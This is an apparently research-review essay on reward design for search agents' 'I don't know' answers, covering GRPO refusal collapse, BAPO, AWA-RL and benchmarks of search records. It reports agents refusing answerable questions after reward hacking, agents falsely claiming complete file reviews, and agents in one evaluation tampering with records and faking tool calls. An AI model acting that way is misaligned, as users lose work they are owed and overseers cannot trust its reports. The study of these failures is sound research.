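One possible reason is that longer rollouts are riskier, because every extra step is another chance to break the required format or exceed a limit. Liu and colleagues, for example, gave a reward of −1 for output in the wrong format and capped each rollout at three searches and 8,192 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Yang and colleagues saw rollouts hit such limits when they tested the agent that Zhang and colleagues had trained, allowing it four searches instead of the 20 turns it had in training. On questions whose evidence they had hidden, 59.6% of its attempts ended with a request for a fifth search, and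 another 13.6% ended because a single turn was too long.

Another candidate is the difficulty of searching, which Zhang and colleagues give as the reason for lazy refusal but do not measure.

If c were zero, searching would never hurt an agent that has learned to report a null after a failed search, because it would still collect w0. A model that guesses instead can either refuse at once for a certain w0, or search and answer for w1 with probability q, where q is the chance that its answer is right. An untrained model with a low q may do better by refusing, even if c is zero.

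### Experiments with a reward for "I don't know"

In a preliminary study, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GRPO on 5,000 questions that each required several linked facts. They gave a reward of 0.5 for "I don't know" only if no rollout in the group had the right answer. The model learned to give up on hard questions, and its accuracy improved less than with a reward for correctness alone.

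The rule fails because the agent's own behavior affects whether the condition holds. If one of eight rollouts solves the question, the others get nothing for giving up, but if all eight give up, none is right and each gets 0.5.

Liu and colleagues later ran the same model on the full test sets of four benchmarks, so their results can be used to compare three rewards. The shares of wrong answers are calculated from their other figures.

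| Reward for "I don't know" | Right | "I don't know" | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.1% | about 0% | about 55% |
| 0.5 if no rollout in the group is right | 37.8% | 35.2% | 27.0% |
| 0.5 always | 30.6% | 53.1% | 16.3% |

The fixed reward prevented far more wrong answers than right ones, so a user who mainly wants to avoid errors might prefer the agent in the last row. But that agent got about 14 fewer questions right in every 100 than the agent trained on correctness alone, which means it gave up on many questions it could have answered.

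Zhang and colleagues varied the fixed reward for a refusal, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and groups of 16 rollouts. A right answer earned 1 and a wrong answer 0. Some runs started from the original model, and others started after a supervised warm-up in which the model learned to imitate 5,000 successful searches by a larger model. The table shows how often the trained agents refused, and how often they were right, on questions that all had answers.

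| Reward for refusing | From scratch: refused | From scratch: right | After warm-up: refused | After warm-up: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.7% | 49.3% | 1.2% | 55.2% |
| 0.05 | 99.9% | 0.0% | – | – |
| 0.10 | 99.9% | 0.0% | – | – |
| 0.20 | 92.1% | 0.0% | 23.9% | 48.8% |
| 0.40 | – | – | 33.8% | 46.9% |
| 0.60 | – | – | 42.1% | 43.8% |
| 0.80 | – | – | 44.1% | 42.6% |

The collapse at 0.05 is surprising because a model that learns to answer about half the questions earns about 0.5 per question, ten times what it gets by refusing them all. The incentive inequality cannot explain this result unless searching carries a very large hidden penalty. After warm-up, the agent responded much more gradually, and a reward of 0.20 removed about 16 wrong answers and about six right ones per 100 questions.

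Another approach is to reward refusals only when they are correct. Zhang and colleagues mixed unanswerable questions into the training set and gave refusals full credit on those questions and none on answerable ones. The agent trained from scratch refused 6.0% of the answerable test questions when 10% of the training questions were unanswerable, 29.3% when 20% were, and 52.2% when 30% were, at which point its accuracy fell to 30.5%.

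This looks less strange if the agent has trouble telling which questions are unanswerable. When 30% of the questions are unanswerable, refusing everything earns an average reward of 0.30. Answering everything earns 0.33 if the agent gets 47% of the answerable questions right, as it did when trained without unanswerable ones. Earlier in training, when accuracy was lower, refusing everything would have earned more. After warm-up, however, the agent hardly learned to refuse, and even with 30% unanswerable questions in the mix it refused only 1.8% of the test questions.

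Both groups of researchers went on to tie the refusal reward to the difficulty of the question.

### A penalty for wrong answers

Instead of rewarding abstention, a developer can penalise wrong answers. Yang and colleagues give +1 for a right answer supported by the retrieved evidence, 0 for abstaining on an answerable question and −λ for a wrong answer. Their first proposition says when answering pays. Suppose the agent has finished searching, has retrieved the passage that contains the answer and believes that its answer is right with probability p. Answering then earns on average

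p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−λ) = p(1 + λ) − λ

Abstaining earns 0, so answering is better only if

p > λ/(1 + λ)

The threshold is 0 if λ = 0, as under a correctness-only reward, 0.09 if λ = 0.1, and 0.5 if λ = 1. A right answer earns only α if the agent never retrieved the passage that supports it, and the threshold becomes λ/(α + λ). With Yang and colleagues' values, λ = 0.1 and α = 0.25, the agent should be at least 29% confident before it answers without the supporting passage.

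The penalty is equivalent to a fixed reward for abstention. Adding λ to every reward and dividing by 1 + λ turns the scores 1, 0 and −λ into 1, λ/(1 + λ) and 0. This does not affect which choice is best, because the same transformation applies to every outcome. A penalty of 0.1 is equivalent to a reward of about 0.09 for abstaining, and a penalty of 1 to a reward of 0.5.

The proposition covers only the choice between answering and abstaining after the search is over, so it does not give the agent a reason to search. Yang and colleagues add a separate bonus for retrieving the passages that lead to the answer. The agent gets this bonus whether it then answers or abstains, so the threshold between the two does not change. The bonus resembles paying a worker for visible effort, but it requires the developer to know in advance which passages matter.

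### Why the size of the reward can disappear

The second proposition concerns GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation. Take a group of G rollouts with no right answer, in which k abstain and earn 0 and the other G − k are wrong and earn −λ. The mean reward is

−λ(G − k)/G

Each abstention is therefore above the mean by λ(G − k)/G, and each wrong answer is below it by λk/G. The standard deviation is

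λ√(k(G − k))/G

Dividing by it cancels λ and leaves

advantage of an abstention = +√((G − k)/k)

advantage of a wrong answer = −√(k/(G − k))

In a group of eight with two abstentions and six wrong answers, each abstention gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong answer gets about −0.58, whether the penalty is 0.1 or 10. Two right answers and six wrong ones received the same advantages in the earlier example, so GRPO reinforces an abstention in this failed group as strongly as a right answer in the earlier one.

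When Yang and colleagues used ordinary GRPO with λ = 0.1, abstention on answerable questions rose to 61–79% within 50 training steps. The penalty should have made the agent abstain only when its confidence was below about 9%, or below 29% when it didn't have the supporting passage.

Their remedy is to subtract the mean but skip the division. With λ = 0.1, the two abstentions in the failed group then get +0.075 each. In a group with two right answers and six wrong ones, each right answer gets +0.825, or 11 times as much, so a small penalty stays small. Runs without the division responded gradually to the penalty. As λ rose from 0 to 0.2, abstention on questions with hidden evidence increased from 31.3% to 44.9%, and accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 24.7% to 20.9%. (Abstention was already fairly common at λ = 0 because the training set included questions with hidden evidence, on which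 abstaining earned +1.)

The same cancellation probably explains much of the collapse that Zhang and colleagues saw, since they also standardise rewards within each group. If wrong answers earn 0 and refusals earn a fixed positive reward, standardising cancels the size of that reward in every group without a right answer. In those groups, a reward of 0.05 has the same effect as 0.5.

The size of the refusal reward matters once the group contains a right answer. Suppose one of the six wrong answers in the group of eight becomes right. With a refusal reward of 0.05, each refusal has an advantage of −0.27, so training discourages refusing. With a reward of 0.5, the advantage is +0.71. A small refusal reward therefore encourages refusals only in groups with no right answer, and its overall effect depends on how common those groups are.

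Refusals can also make failed groups more common. If each attempt has a 0.3 chance of being right and all eight rollouts try, only about 6% of groups fail. If six refuse and two try, 49% fail. More failed groups encourage refusal more strongly, which reduces attempts further. When every rollout refuses, all the advantages are zero, so the reward does not push the model back towards searching.

Most of these experiments count refusals but not queries, so an agent may still have searched properly before refusing. For more direct evidence, Yang and colleagues planted eight copies of a false claim in the search index and recorded how often agents still reached the passage with the true answer. An agent trained with the penalty and without warm-up reached it in 9.4% of attempts, compared with 15.9% for an agent trained on exact matches. The penalised agent abstained far more often when the evidence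 was hidden (32.5% against 1.4%), but it seems to have searched less well. Each figure comes from a single training run.

### Why warm-up helps

A refusal reward of 0.20 produced 92.1% refusals from scratch but only 23.9% after warm-up. Zhang and colleagues do not isolate the cause of this difference, so the explanations here are interpretation.

Warm-up may work by making right answers more common. After imitating successful searches, and before any reinforcement learning, the model answered 53.0% of the test questions correctly. More right answers mean fewer failed groups, so a small refusal reward has fewer chances to affect training. In the incentive inequality, warm-up raises d and lowers whatever hidden penalty c stands for.

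This may be only part of the reason, because the original model could already answer some of the questions. Liu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a search tool and a suitable prompt, and it averaged about 39% on the same three benchmarks without further training. But their prompt and search set-up were different, and neither paper reports how many groups contained no right answer.

Warm-up may also leave the model with few refusals to reinforce. The model imitated only searches that ended in right answers, and it refused none of the test questions before reinforcement learning began. GRPO can strengthen a refusal only if some rollout produces one. This would explain why the warmed-up agent didn't learn to refuse the unanswerable questions, even though refusing them earned full credit. Some rollouts must have contained refusals, though, since a fixed reward of 0.20 raised the refusal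 rate to 23.9%.

If warm-up works by improving the search, the agent finds more answers and may still be willing to report an honest null. If warm-up works by removing refusals, it removes the honest ones too, and the agent may go back to guessing when the evidence is missing.

Yang and colleagues designed their warm-up to teach both searching and abstaining. They observed that untrained agents rarely searched past misleading first results, which left reinforcement learning with few good searches to build on. So they gave a 32-billion-parameter model hints about which articles led to the answer, then trained the smaller model on the recorded searches with the hints removed. When the evidence was hidden, they kept an abstention only if it followed at least three searches, so the smaller model never saw an example of abstaining without searching.

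With this warm-up, the trained agent reached the true passage past the eight false copies in 25.8% of attempts, compared with 9.4% without it. Abstention on questions with hidden evidence rose much less, from 32.5% to 37.6%. The agent still abstained on 27.8% of questions whose evidence was available, so it had learned only weakly to distinguish missing evidence from evidence it had failed to find, even though its examples contained three or more searches.

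## Rewards that depend on how hard the question is

With a fixed reward for abstaining, an agent gets as much reward for giving up on an easy question as on a hard one. One fix is to reward "I don't know" only when the question seems beyond the agent. Two methods do this for search agents. BAPO (boundary-aware policy optimization) estimates a question's difficulty from the agent's attempts during training, and AWA-RL (abstention-aware reinforcement learning) measures it before training.

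### BAPO: credit when every attempt fails

BAPO starts from a rule that Liu and colleagues tried in their preliminary study. The rule gives 0.5 for "I don't know" only if no rollout in the group is right. Their correctness reward gives partial credit for answers that overlap with the reference, and any positive score in the group cancels the 0.5. This rule alone made agents give up too readily, so BAPO also controls when the 0.5 is available.

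Early in training, while the agent is still learning to search, BAPO rewards abstaining only if "I don't know" makes up less than 5% of answers. When Liu and colleagues set this threshold to zero, the agent stopped abstaining completely and never resumed, since GRPO cannot reinforce an answer that no rollout produces. BAPO drops the 5% condition once the agent's score on held-out questions has stalled for five steps. In a run with a 14-billion-parameter model, abstention fell from 20% to 5% over the first 60 steps and later climbed above 25%.

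In this later stage, BAPO also allows for bad luck. An agent with a one-in-ten chance of solving a question on each independent attempt will fail all eight attempts 43% of the time. When a group contains neither a right answer nor an "I don't know", BAPO therefore draws a fresh set of attempts, up to twice. With two redraws, the chance that all 24 attempts fail is 8%.

Finally, BAPO counts the different answers in each group of eight rollouts. If there are four or more, it withholds the credit, because Liu and colleagues take variety as a sign that the agent is still exploring. If there are fewer, they assume the agent has settled on its answer, and the credit applies.

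They used the same 5,000 training questions as before, with eight rollouts per question and at most three searches per rollout. Each search returned five passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. The table compares BAPO with ordinary GRPO on the four benchmarks from the earlier comparison of rewards. Accuracy is the share of all questions the agent got right, and precision is the share it got right among those it answered.

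| Qwen2.5 model | Accuracy, GRPO → BAPO | Precision, GRPO → BAPO |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 45.1% → 44.8% | 45.1% → 52.9% |
| 7 billion | 51.7% → 50.5% | 51.7% → 57.8% |
| 14 billion | 56.6% → 54.0% | 56.6% → 65.7% |

With the 7-billion-parameter model, BAPO removed about twelve wrong answers per 100 questions and lost about one right answer, a much better trade-off than with the fixed reward.

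Most of the benefit seems to come from suspending the credit early on. In tests with the smallest model, dropping the diversity rule lowered accuracy from 44.8% to 43.3% and raised abstention from 16.8% to 20.4%. Dropping the early suspension as well left only the original rule, and the agent again abstained on more than a third of questions. Removing resampling made little difference, leaving accuracy at 43.4%.

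Differences this small may be noise. In the run with the floor at zero, the agent had no abstentions left to reward, so its training should have closely resembled ordinary GRPO. Yet it reached 40.7% accuracy, compared with 45.1% for GRPO.

Liu and colleagues also checked whether BAPO's agents abstained on suitable questions. The GRPO agent, judged over five attempts, failed on 76.7% of the questions that the 7-billion-parameter BAPO agent declined. It was wrong on about 48% of all questions in the main test, so the BAPO agent did tend to decline harder ones. But the GRPO agent, which was built from the same model and had the same search tool, could answer nearly a quarter of the declined questions.

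### AWA-RL: a price for each question

Zhang and colleagues estimate difficulty before the main training begins. They run a model trained without any reward for abstention on every training question and record its success rate, p. The base reward for refusing that question is then

1 − p^γ

where p counts as at least 0.05. The exponent γ, which they call the "courage" factor, lies between 0 and 1. Lowering it makes refusal pay less on every question.

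Refusing earns a reward of 1 − p^γ, where p is the model's success rate on the question, and attempting earns p on average. With γ = 1, refusing earns 0.95 on a question the model solves 5% of the time and 0.50 on one it solves half the time. With γ = 0.2, these rewards fall to about 0.45 and 0.13. Refusing still earns more than attempting on the harder question (0.45 against 0.05), but attempting now earns more on the easier one (0.50 against 0.13). With γ = 0.2, the two rewards are equal at a success rate of about 25%, compared with 50% when γ = 1.

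A second term adjusts the reward for refusing according to how often the agent currently refuses. The expected refusal rate for a batch of questions is the average of 1 − p^γ across them. The reward falls if the agent refuses more often than that, reaching −1 if it refuses everything, and rises towards 1 if it refuses less often. Suppose the expected rate is 20% and the agent refuses 60% of the time. This is halfway from 20% to 100%, so the reward on the hard question moves halfway from 0.45 to −1, which is about −0.27. If the agent refused 10% of the time, the reward would rise to about 0.73. Zhang and colleagues smooth these adjustments over successive training steps.

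This penalty probably does more to prevent collapse than the base reward. In a group with no right answer, dividing by the standard deviation makes refusal rewards of 0.45 and 0.13 equivalent, but it does not change the sign of a reward. A reward of −0.27 therefore still ranks a refusal below a wrong answer, which earns 0, so training pushes the agent away from refusing. This may be why the agent trained from scratch with γ = 0.2 refused only 24.6% of the test questions, whereas a fixed reward of just 0.05 produced an agent that refused nearly all of them.

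The next table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after the supervised warm-up, on the same test questions as before.

| γ | Base reward at p = 0.05 | Base reward at p = 0.5 | Refused | Accuracy | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 38.3% | 45.8% | 73.8% |
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.29 | 30.6% | 48.4% | 69.9% |
| 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.16 | 22.5% | 50.9% | 66.4% |
| 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.13 | 19.2% | 52.9% | 66.2% |
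| 0.125 | 0.31 | 0.08 | 12.5% | 54.5% | 62.8% |
| No reward for refusing | 0 | 0 | 1.2% | 55.2% | 55.9% |

Zhang and colleagues prefer γ = 0.2. Compared with no reward for refusing, it raised precision from 55.9% to 66.2% and lowered accuracy from 55.2% to 52.9%. That is about 16 fewer wrong answers and two fewer right ones per 100 questions. The fixed reward of 0.20 also removed about 16 wrong answers, but it removed six right ones too.

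However, the warmed-up agent refused more often on an easier test set than on a harder one. Without a reward for refusing, it answered 39.2% of questions correctly on MuSiQue and 59.1% on 2WikiMultiHopQA, two of the three test sets. With γ = 0.2, it refused 13.7% of the MuSiQue questions and 34.1% of the 2WikiMultiHopQA questions. The agent trained from scratch refused more often on the harder set, as expected, with 38.7% on MuSiQue and 16.3% on 2WikiMultiHopQA.

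The choice of training questions also matters for null reports. Zhang and colleagues discarded every question that the model failed on all its trial attempts, because such questions provide little training signal under GRPO. Every refusal that earned credit was therefore on a question the model had solved at least once. The agent could learn to admit that a particular attempt had gone badly, but it had little chance to learn what a search looks like when the answer is missing from the sources.

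### Difficulty is not effort

Both methods assume that an agent's repeated failure on a question justifies a null report. Liu and colleagues defend this assumption with a test of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The share of questions the model solved at least once rose as they allowed more attempts per question, then levelled off at around 32 attempts. They conclude that the remaining failures come from the agent's limits rather than bad luck.

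Some independent evidence suggests that models can detect these limits. *Search2Skill* (2026) gave four Qwen3 models science questions that they could answer directly or research first. They chose to research 27 to 36 percentage points more often on questions they eventually got wrong than on those they got right. But detecting that a question is hard is different from judging whether a search for its answer was adequate.

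Repeated attempts can all fail for the same reason. Suppose eight rollouts attempt the question about drugs A and B. Seven send one query each and write "I don't know", while the eighth searches three times and names the wrong trial. No rollout is right and there are only two different answers, so in BAPO's later stage the seven abstentions each receive a reward of 0.5. After GRPO's standardisation, each abstention has an advantage of +0.38 and the eighth rollout has −2.65. Training then discourages the only rollout that searched properly, including its queries. Resampling does not help, because it applies only to groups without an "I don't know". The diversity rule adds to the problem because it rewards abstention when the rollouts are alike, even though eight similar failures provide little more evidence than one.

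Liu and colleagues illustrate BAPO's success with an example that shows the same weakness. The question asks where the director of the film *Winds of the Pampas* was born. The agent trained with GRPO searched for the director, found no mention of the film, and settled on an unrelated Argentine director born in Shanghai. The agent trained with BAPO sent one query, got pages about other films with "Pampas" in the title, remarked that the film might not be well known, and answered "I don't know". This was better for the user than the GRPO agent's answer, which relied on an invented connection. But the null was premature, because the question had an answer and the agent had used only one of its three searches.

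Failure can also reflect the agent's skill or the limit on its searches. When Yang and colleagues tested the published AWA-RL model on questions with their evidence intact, it got 24.3% right with up to four searches and 30.4% with up to eight. About six questions in 100 were therefore too hard only because of the four-search cap. BAPO measures difficulty under a cap of three searches, so its agents can earn credit for abstaining on questions they would have answered correctly with a fourth.

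The opposite error occurs when the answer is missing from the sources but guesses sometimes match the answer key. If each guess has a 20% chance of matching, eight independent guesses have an 83% chance of including at least one match. BAPO then treats the question as one the agent can answer and gives no reward for an honest null. AWA-RL has a similar problem when the model guesses at random on a yes-or-no question and is right half the time. With γ = 0.2, refusing earns a base reward of only 0.13, while guessing earns 0.50 on average.

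Neither method would distinguish between the three agents that looked for the drug trial, even with a perfect measure of difficulty, because all three faced the same question. Their abstention rewards don't depend on how many sources the agent tried or how much its queries differed from one another.

Rewarding nulls more on hard questions also weakens the incentive to search for their answers. In the earlier inequality, the gain from searching is the chance of success, p, multiplied by the extra reward for a find. With γ = 0.2, the gain is 0.5 × 0.87 = 0.44 on the question that the model solves half the time, but only 0.05 × 0.55 = 0.03 on the hard one. If searching carried even a small hidden penalty, the model would do better to refuse the hard question immediately.

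Zhang and colleagues also use a reward that relates to the search. A judge checks whether the passages an agent cites cover the evidence needed for the answer, and this score carries more weight than the reward for answering or refusing. This gives the agent a reason to look for relevant passages, but the developer must know what the evidence is. The score also measures what the agent cited, which may be very little after a wide search that found nothing.

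One of their own examples shows that the abstention reward does not depend on how much the agent searched. The question asks how many miles of highway there are in the city where the Yongle emperor greeted a certain guest. The agent searched six times, identified the city as Nanjing and found the right Wikipedia passage, but the number had been lost from the stored text. It answered "not enough information" and explained which figure was missing. This is close to an honest null result, but an agent that refused the question without searching would earn the same reward.

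Related methods use more information about the search, though for other purposes. *SAAS* (2026) counts an agent's searches to discourage unnecessary ones. If a question needs searching, the reward deducts a penalty for each search beyond the smallest number used by any correct rollout. The penalty applies only to correct answers, so it neither checks nor encourages the effort behind a null result. *Trust Within?* (Feng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) combines the model's certainty about what it already knows with the quality of what it retrieves. However, the retrieved passages may be poor either because the sources lack the answer or because the agent wrote a poor query.

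### An outside test of AWA-RL

Yang and colleagues tested the published AWA-RL model on questions whose supporting passages they had hidden from the search tool. With its own prompt and up to four searches, the model abstained on 0.0% of them. The untrained Qwen2.5-7B abstained on nearly half of such questions when its prompt allowed it to.

They then examined every attempt on one of their two test sets. The model gave a wrong answer in 26.8% of them. The rest were the unfinished attempts described earlier, and most of those ended with a request for a fifth search.

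Zhang and colleagues would probably call this an unfair test of their method. They had trained the agent to work with up to 20 turns, and an agent that would keep searching has not yet decided whether to abstain. On Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, they caution that the model's reliability depends on the prompt, search tool, text-generation settings and subject matter. Yang and colleagues' search tool returned three passages per query by default, while the original returned five.

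Part of this reply is well supported. Yang and colleagues also saw the model abstain on only 0.2% to 1.1% of questions in ordinary benchmarks, including the three on which Zhang and colleagues had reported refusal rates of roughly 10% to 34% with γ = 0.2. If the published model is the γ = 0.2 version, abstention had almost disappeared even where nobody had hidden any evidence. In that case, the change of set-up must have contributed to the result, not just an inability to notice missing evidence.

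Some refusals may also have been missed because of their wording. Yang and colleagues' software detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "insufficient information" and "cannot be determined". The examples they list do not include "not enough information", the phrase that AWA-RL trains models to use. If the software missed that phrase, some refusals could be among the 26.8% of attempts counted as wrong answers. Missed refusals could not account for the other 73.2%, which never reached a final answer.

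Other parts of the reply are weaker. The prompt from AWA-RL's training explicitly allows the agent to answer "not enough information", so if Yang and colleagues reproduced it faithfully, the lack of such an option probably doesn't explain why the model rarely abstained. A larger budget barely helped. With up to eight searches, the model abstained on 0.5% to 0.6% of the questions with hidden evidence. A test with all 20 turns might give a different result, but a user limited to four or eight searches still needs the agent to report what it has failed to find when the searches run out.

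## What the search record shows, and who reads it

To tell the four-source agent from the two-query agent, which neither BAPO nor AWA-RL can do, somebody has to read the search record.

### What a usable record contains

For the question about drugs A and B, a usable record contains at least:

- every query exactly as the agent sent it, with the tool it used and any filters
- the results that came back, and how many there were in total
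- the text that entered the model's context, meaning the text the model could actually read
- errors, time-outs and any sign that a tool cut its output short

The exact wording of a query matters because a single term can decide the result. An entry such as "searched for vice presidents, found none" would omit the unrecognised filter that caused the empty result. A list of opened pages is also not enough, because a tool may pass only the first part of a long page to the model.

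Some agents hand parts of a job to subagents, separate runs of a model that report back to the main one. The record has to cover the subagents' work too. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) had to collect the subagents' logs separately before they could tell what an agent had read.

The software that runs the agent must write the record, because one use of the record is to check the agent's own account of its search. The agent should also be unable to alter the record. Smyth and colleagues cite a 2026 cybersecurity evaluation during which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The agents expected the scorer to inspect their records and tried ways of tampering with them. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts.

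### Agents that say they reviewed everything

Smyth and colleagues' OverclaimBench compares what agents say they did with the record of what they did. In its five file-review tasks, the agent turns a software team's backlog into a planning brief, vets a collection of mathematical proofs, audits a billing service for security problems, reviews an infrastructure configuration, or decides whether a payments service is ready for release. All the files for a task fit within each model's context window. The prompt asks the agent to say how it scoped its review and doesn't pressure it to cut corners.

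Eight proprietary models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-sol, ran in their makers' coding tools, and four open-weight models ran in Claude Code. Each model attempted each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three tasks involving code. This gave 1,140 runs.

An agent counted as having "touched" a file if at least one line found in no other file of the task entered its context or that of one of its subagents. This rule was lenient, since a single search hit from a long file was enough, although seeing only the file's name was not. Software applied the rule without any model's judgement. Claude Opus 4.8, acting as judge, then compared the agent's report with the list of touched and untouched files.

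Agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the agent either claimed a complete review or did not mention the gap.

| What the agent did | Runs | Share of runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 366 | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| Missed files and said so | 152 | 13.3% | 76.8% |
| Missed files and did not mention it | 213 | 18.7% | 42.0% |
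| Missed files and claimed a complete review | 409 | 35.9% | 58.2% |

Among incomplete runs, the share with a misleading report ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. In a further 1,200 runs with six of the models, Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited subagents. Requiring them led agents to touch every file more often. But when agents still missed files, 83% to 100% of their reports, depending on the model, did not disclose it.

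### What the planted defects say about "no problems found"

The last column of the table comes from the one to four defects that Smyth and colleagues planted in the files for each task. Before running any agent, they listed the lines a reader would need to recognise each defect. They also checked that a model shown only the relevant files reported the defect, and that it stopped reporting it once they removed the defect.

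Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when all the listed lines had entered their context, and 1.8% of the time otherwise. They reported about half of the defects overall, which implies they had read the full evidence for roughly 60% of them.

"No problems found" is a null report, and these two rates are estimates of the probability (d) that the agent detects a defect if there is one. Suppose a piece of code has an even chance of containing one such defect. If the agent read the relevant lines (d = 0.83), a report of no problems lowers that chance to 0.14. If it did not (d = 0.02), the chance stays at about 0.50, so the report is almost no evidence that the defect is absent.

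A user who reads the record doesn't know which lines matter and can check only how much the agent covered, which is less informative but still helps. Agents that touched every file found 67.6% of the defects, while agents that falsely claimed to have done so found 41.8%. If the chance that a defect exists is again even at the start, it falls to 0.24 after a null result from the first group and 0.37 after one from the second. Some of this difference may come from the tasks themselves, because agents completed some reviews more often than others and some defects were harder to spot. Touching every file is also a weak standard, since 17.8% of the runs that met it had read less than half of the lines.

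Agents that admitted a gap missed the most defects, but their users knew the review was incomplete, so a "no problems found" from one of these agents would not have misled them in the same way.

The proportions should not be applied to research agents in general. The benchmark has only five tasks, which Smyth and colleagues made demanding because simpler collections of files did not reliably produce the behavior. They also refined the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the comparison between models. Every task contained a defect, so a report of no problems was always wrong, and the benchmark cannot show how agents describe a review of sound code. Coverage is also easy to calculate for a folder because it has a fixed list of files, but nobody has such a list for the web.

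Agents in other settings also stop early and present their work as complete. *BABA-Bench* (2026) tests agents that act on behalf of patients. Of 1,053 incomplete runs, 71% ended because the agent declared itself finished while required work remained, and only about a fifth reached the limit on actions. *DOGBENCH* (Liu, Silva and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,267 documentation changes written by agents and found that in 33.1% the agent had stopped before reaching the decisive evidence.

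*CAVEAT* (2026) studies agents that shop in an online store. Agents that bought the best product had searched more widely than those that did not, but both groups frequently stated that they had searched enough. In the hardest version, GPT-5.6 Sol failed in 50 episodes, each time stopping on page 1 of 88. An agent's statement that it searched thoroughly is therefore very weak evidence that it did.

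### Did the agent have enough to answer?

Open questions have no set list of files to search, so several benchmarks instead assess whether the agent had gathered enough evidence when it stopped.

Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Deep Search*, did this with WebDetective, a set of 200 questions that each require following a chain of Wikipedia pages. One asks who the father of Kane Cornes is. The agent has to go from Kane's page to his brother Chad, then to Chad's stepmother Nicole, then to her husband, Graham. Song and colleagues masked the names elsewhere in their copy of Wikipedia, so an agent could discover each person only by visiting the previous person's page. The record shows how far along the chain the agent got. If the agent skipped a link, they asked the model separately whether it already knew that fact.

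In WebDetective, an agent has sufficient knowledge if the pages it visited and the facts it already knew cover the whole chain, or if a judge can answer the question from the visited pages alone. WebDetective scores the agent's refusals separately from its use of what it found. The "good refusal" score is the harmonic mean (F1) of the share of the agent's refusals made when its knowledge was insufficient and the share of insufficient cases it refused, so it is high only if both shares are high. The score for using knowledge is calculated similarly.

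| Model | Sufficient knowledge | Good refusal | Use of knowledge | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-Pro | 71.0% | 9.4% | 49.4% | 56.0% |
| GPT-5 | 79.0% | 8.9% | 49.6% | 50.5% |
| Grok-4 | 74.0% | 37.6% | 56.2% | 50.5% |
| Doubao-1.6-Flash | 54.5% | 54.0% | 19.5% | 13.5% |

GPT-5 and Grok-4 gave the same share of right answers, but Grok-4 was much better at refusing when it lacked the evidence, a difference that an accuracy score would not show. The 25 models in the test date from 2025 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

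A good refusal in this sense can still be a premature null. An agent that opens one page and gives up has insufficient knowledge, so its refusal counts as good, even though all 200 questions had answers within reach and further searching could have found them. Song and colleagues limit this problem by multiplying the average of the two F1 scores by the share of questions on which the agent had sufficient knowledge. This works only because the questions have answers. If no trial of drugs A and B exists, an agent can search thoroughly and still lack enough evidence to name either drug. Sufficient evidence is a good test of when to answer, but judging whether a null is honest requires testing whether the search was adequate.

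SeekBench checks the evidence at every step of a search. In *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?*, Shao, Lin and colleagues (2025) had experts annotate 190 records, then used GPT-4.1-mini to label 28,493 more in the same way. Evidence counts as good if it is clear and sufficient to answer the question. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered without ever reaching good evidence in 63.1% of its runs, compared with 51.1% when worked examples were added to the prompt and 35.3% for four agents trained by reinforcement learning. The trained agents were right 31.6% of the time when they answered with good evidence and 8.4% of the time without it.

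The improvement from training is compatible with the earlier finding that correctness rewards remove abstention, because an agent that searches better finds good evidence more often and so has fewer chances to answer without it. The loss of abstention did most harm when answers were hidden, and SeekBench did not hide any. The records also support the earlier point about repetition. Agents recovered from poor results fastest by refining a query or following up a lead, while repeating a query hardly helped.

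Ko, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Enough Not Enough?*, track the evidence for each part of a question. For the drug trial, their method would list three separate conditions: the trial is randomised, it compares A with B, and the patients are children. After each step, a model records whether the results support, refute or leave open each condition for each candidate answer. It also records whether the agent seems to believe the condition is met.

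Comparing the evidence with the agent's beliefs shows how a search went wrong. Ko and colleagues use "premature exit" for an agent that stops without ever addressing a condition that is still open, and "stagnation" for one that still has an open condition but has changed nothing in the table over the last three steps. They studied agents that gave answers, but the two-query agent and the rewording agent would fit these descriptions quite well.

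Across 215 questions with at least three conditions each, even Tongyi DeepResearch, the most accurate agent, gave answers with an unsupported or refuted condition 52.1% of the time. When an agent using gpt-oss-120b was shown the table while it searched, such answers fell from 76.3% to 49.8%, and accuracy rose from 39.1% to 50.7%. Human checkers found that the method identified these answers with 93% accuracy, so a model can read a search record fairly well if it is asked a narrow question about one step at a time.

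### Judges and faults with known labels

Software can count the files an agent touched, but it can't easily determine whether forty queries explored different possibilities. Developers who want to assess that at scale usually use a judge. They can test how well the judge does this by giving it records that contain known faults.

Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, simulated a customer-support desk where a script handled every request correctly. The script verified the customer, looked up the order and the refund policy, checked eligibility, acted and replied. Mohammadi then made copies of these runs with one step altered, such as a refund without the eligibility check. The test set had 100 clean runs and 300 faulty ones, with six types of fault, four of which left the final reply unchanged.

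A judge with 14 billion parameters, shown only the request and the reply, flagged between 34% and 76% of the faulty runs of those four types. This looks like partial success, but for these faults the judge received the same text as for the clean originals, and it flagged those just as often. Mohammadi therefore recommends reporting the difference:

Δ = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their clean originals flagged

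Here Δ was zero. It would also average zero for any judge that saw only the words "none found" from the three agents in the drug example. An even smaller judge, with 8 billion parameters, saw every step, but it flagged every clean run as well as 99% of the faulty ones.

When the larger judge saw every step and was told to check each one, it flagged all 200 faults that left the reply unchanged and none of the 100 clean runs. When it still saw every step but was told to assess only the reply, Δ fell from 1.00 to 0.69.

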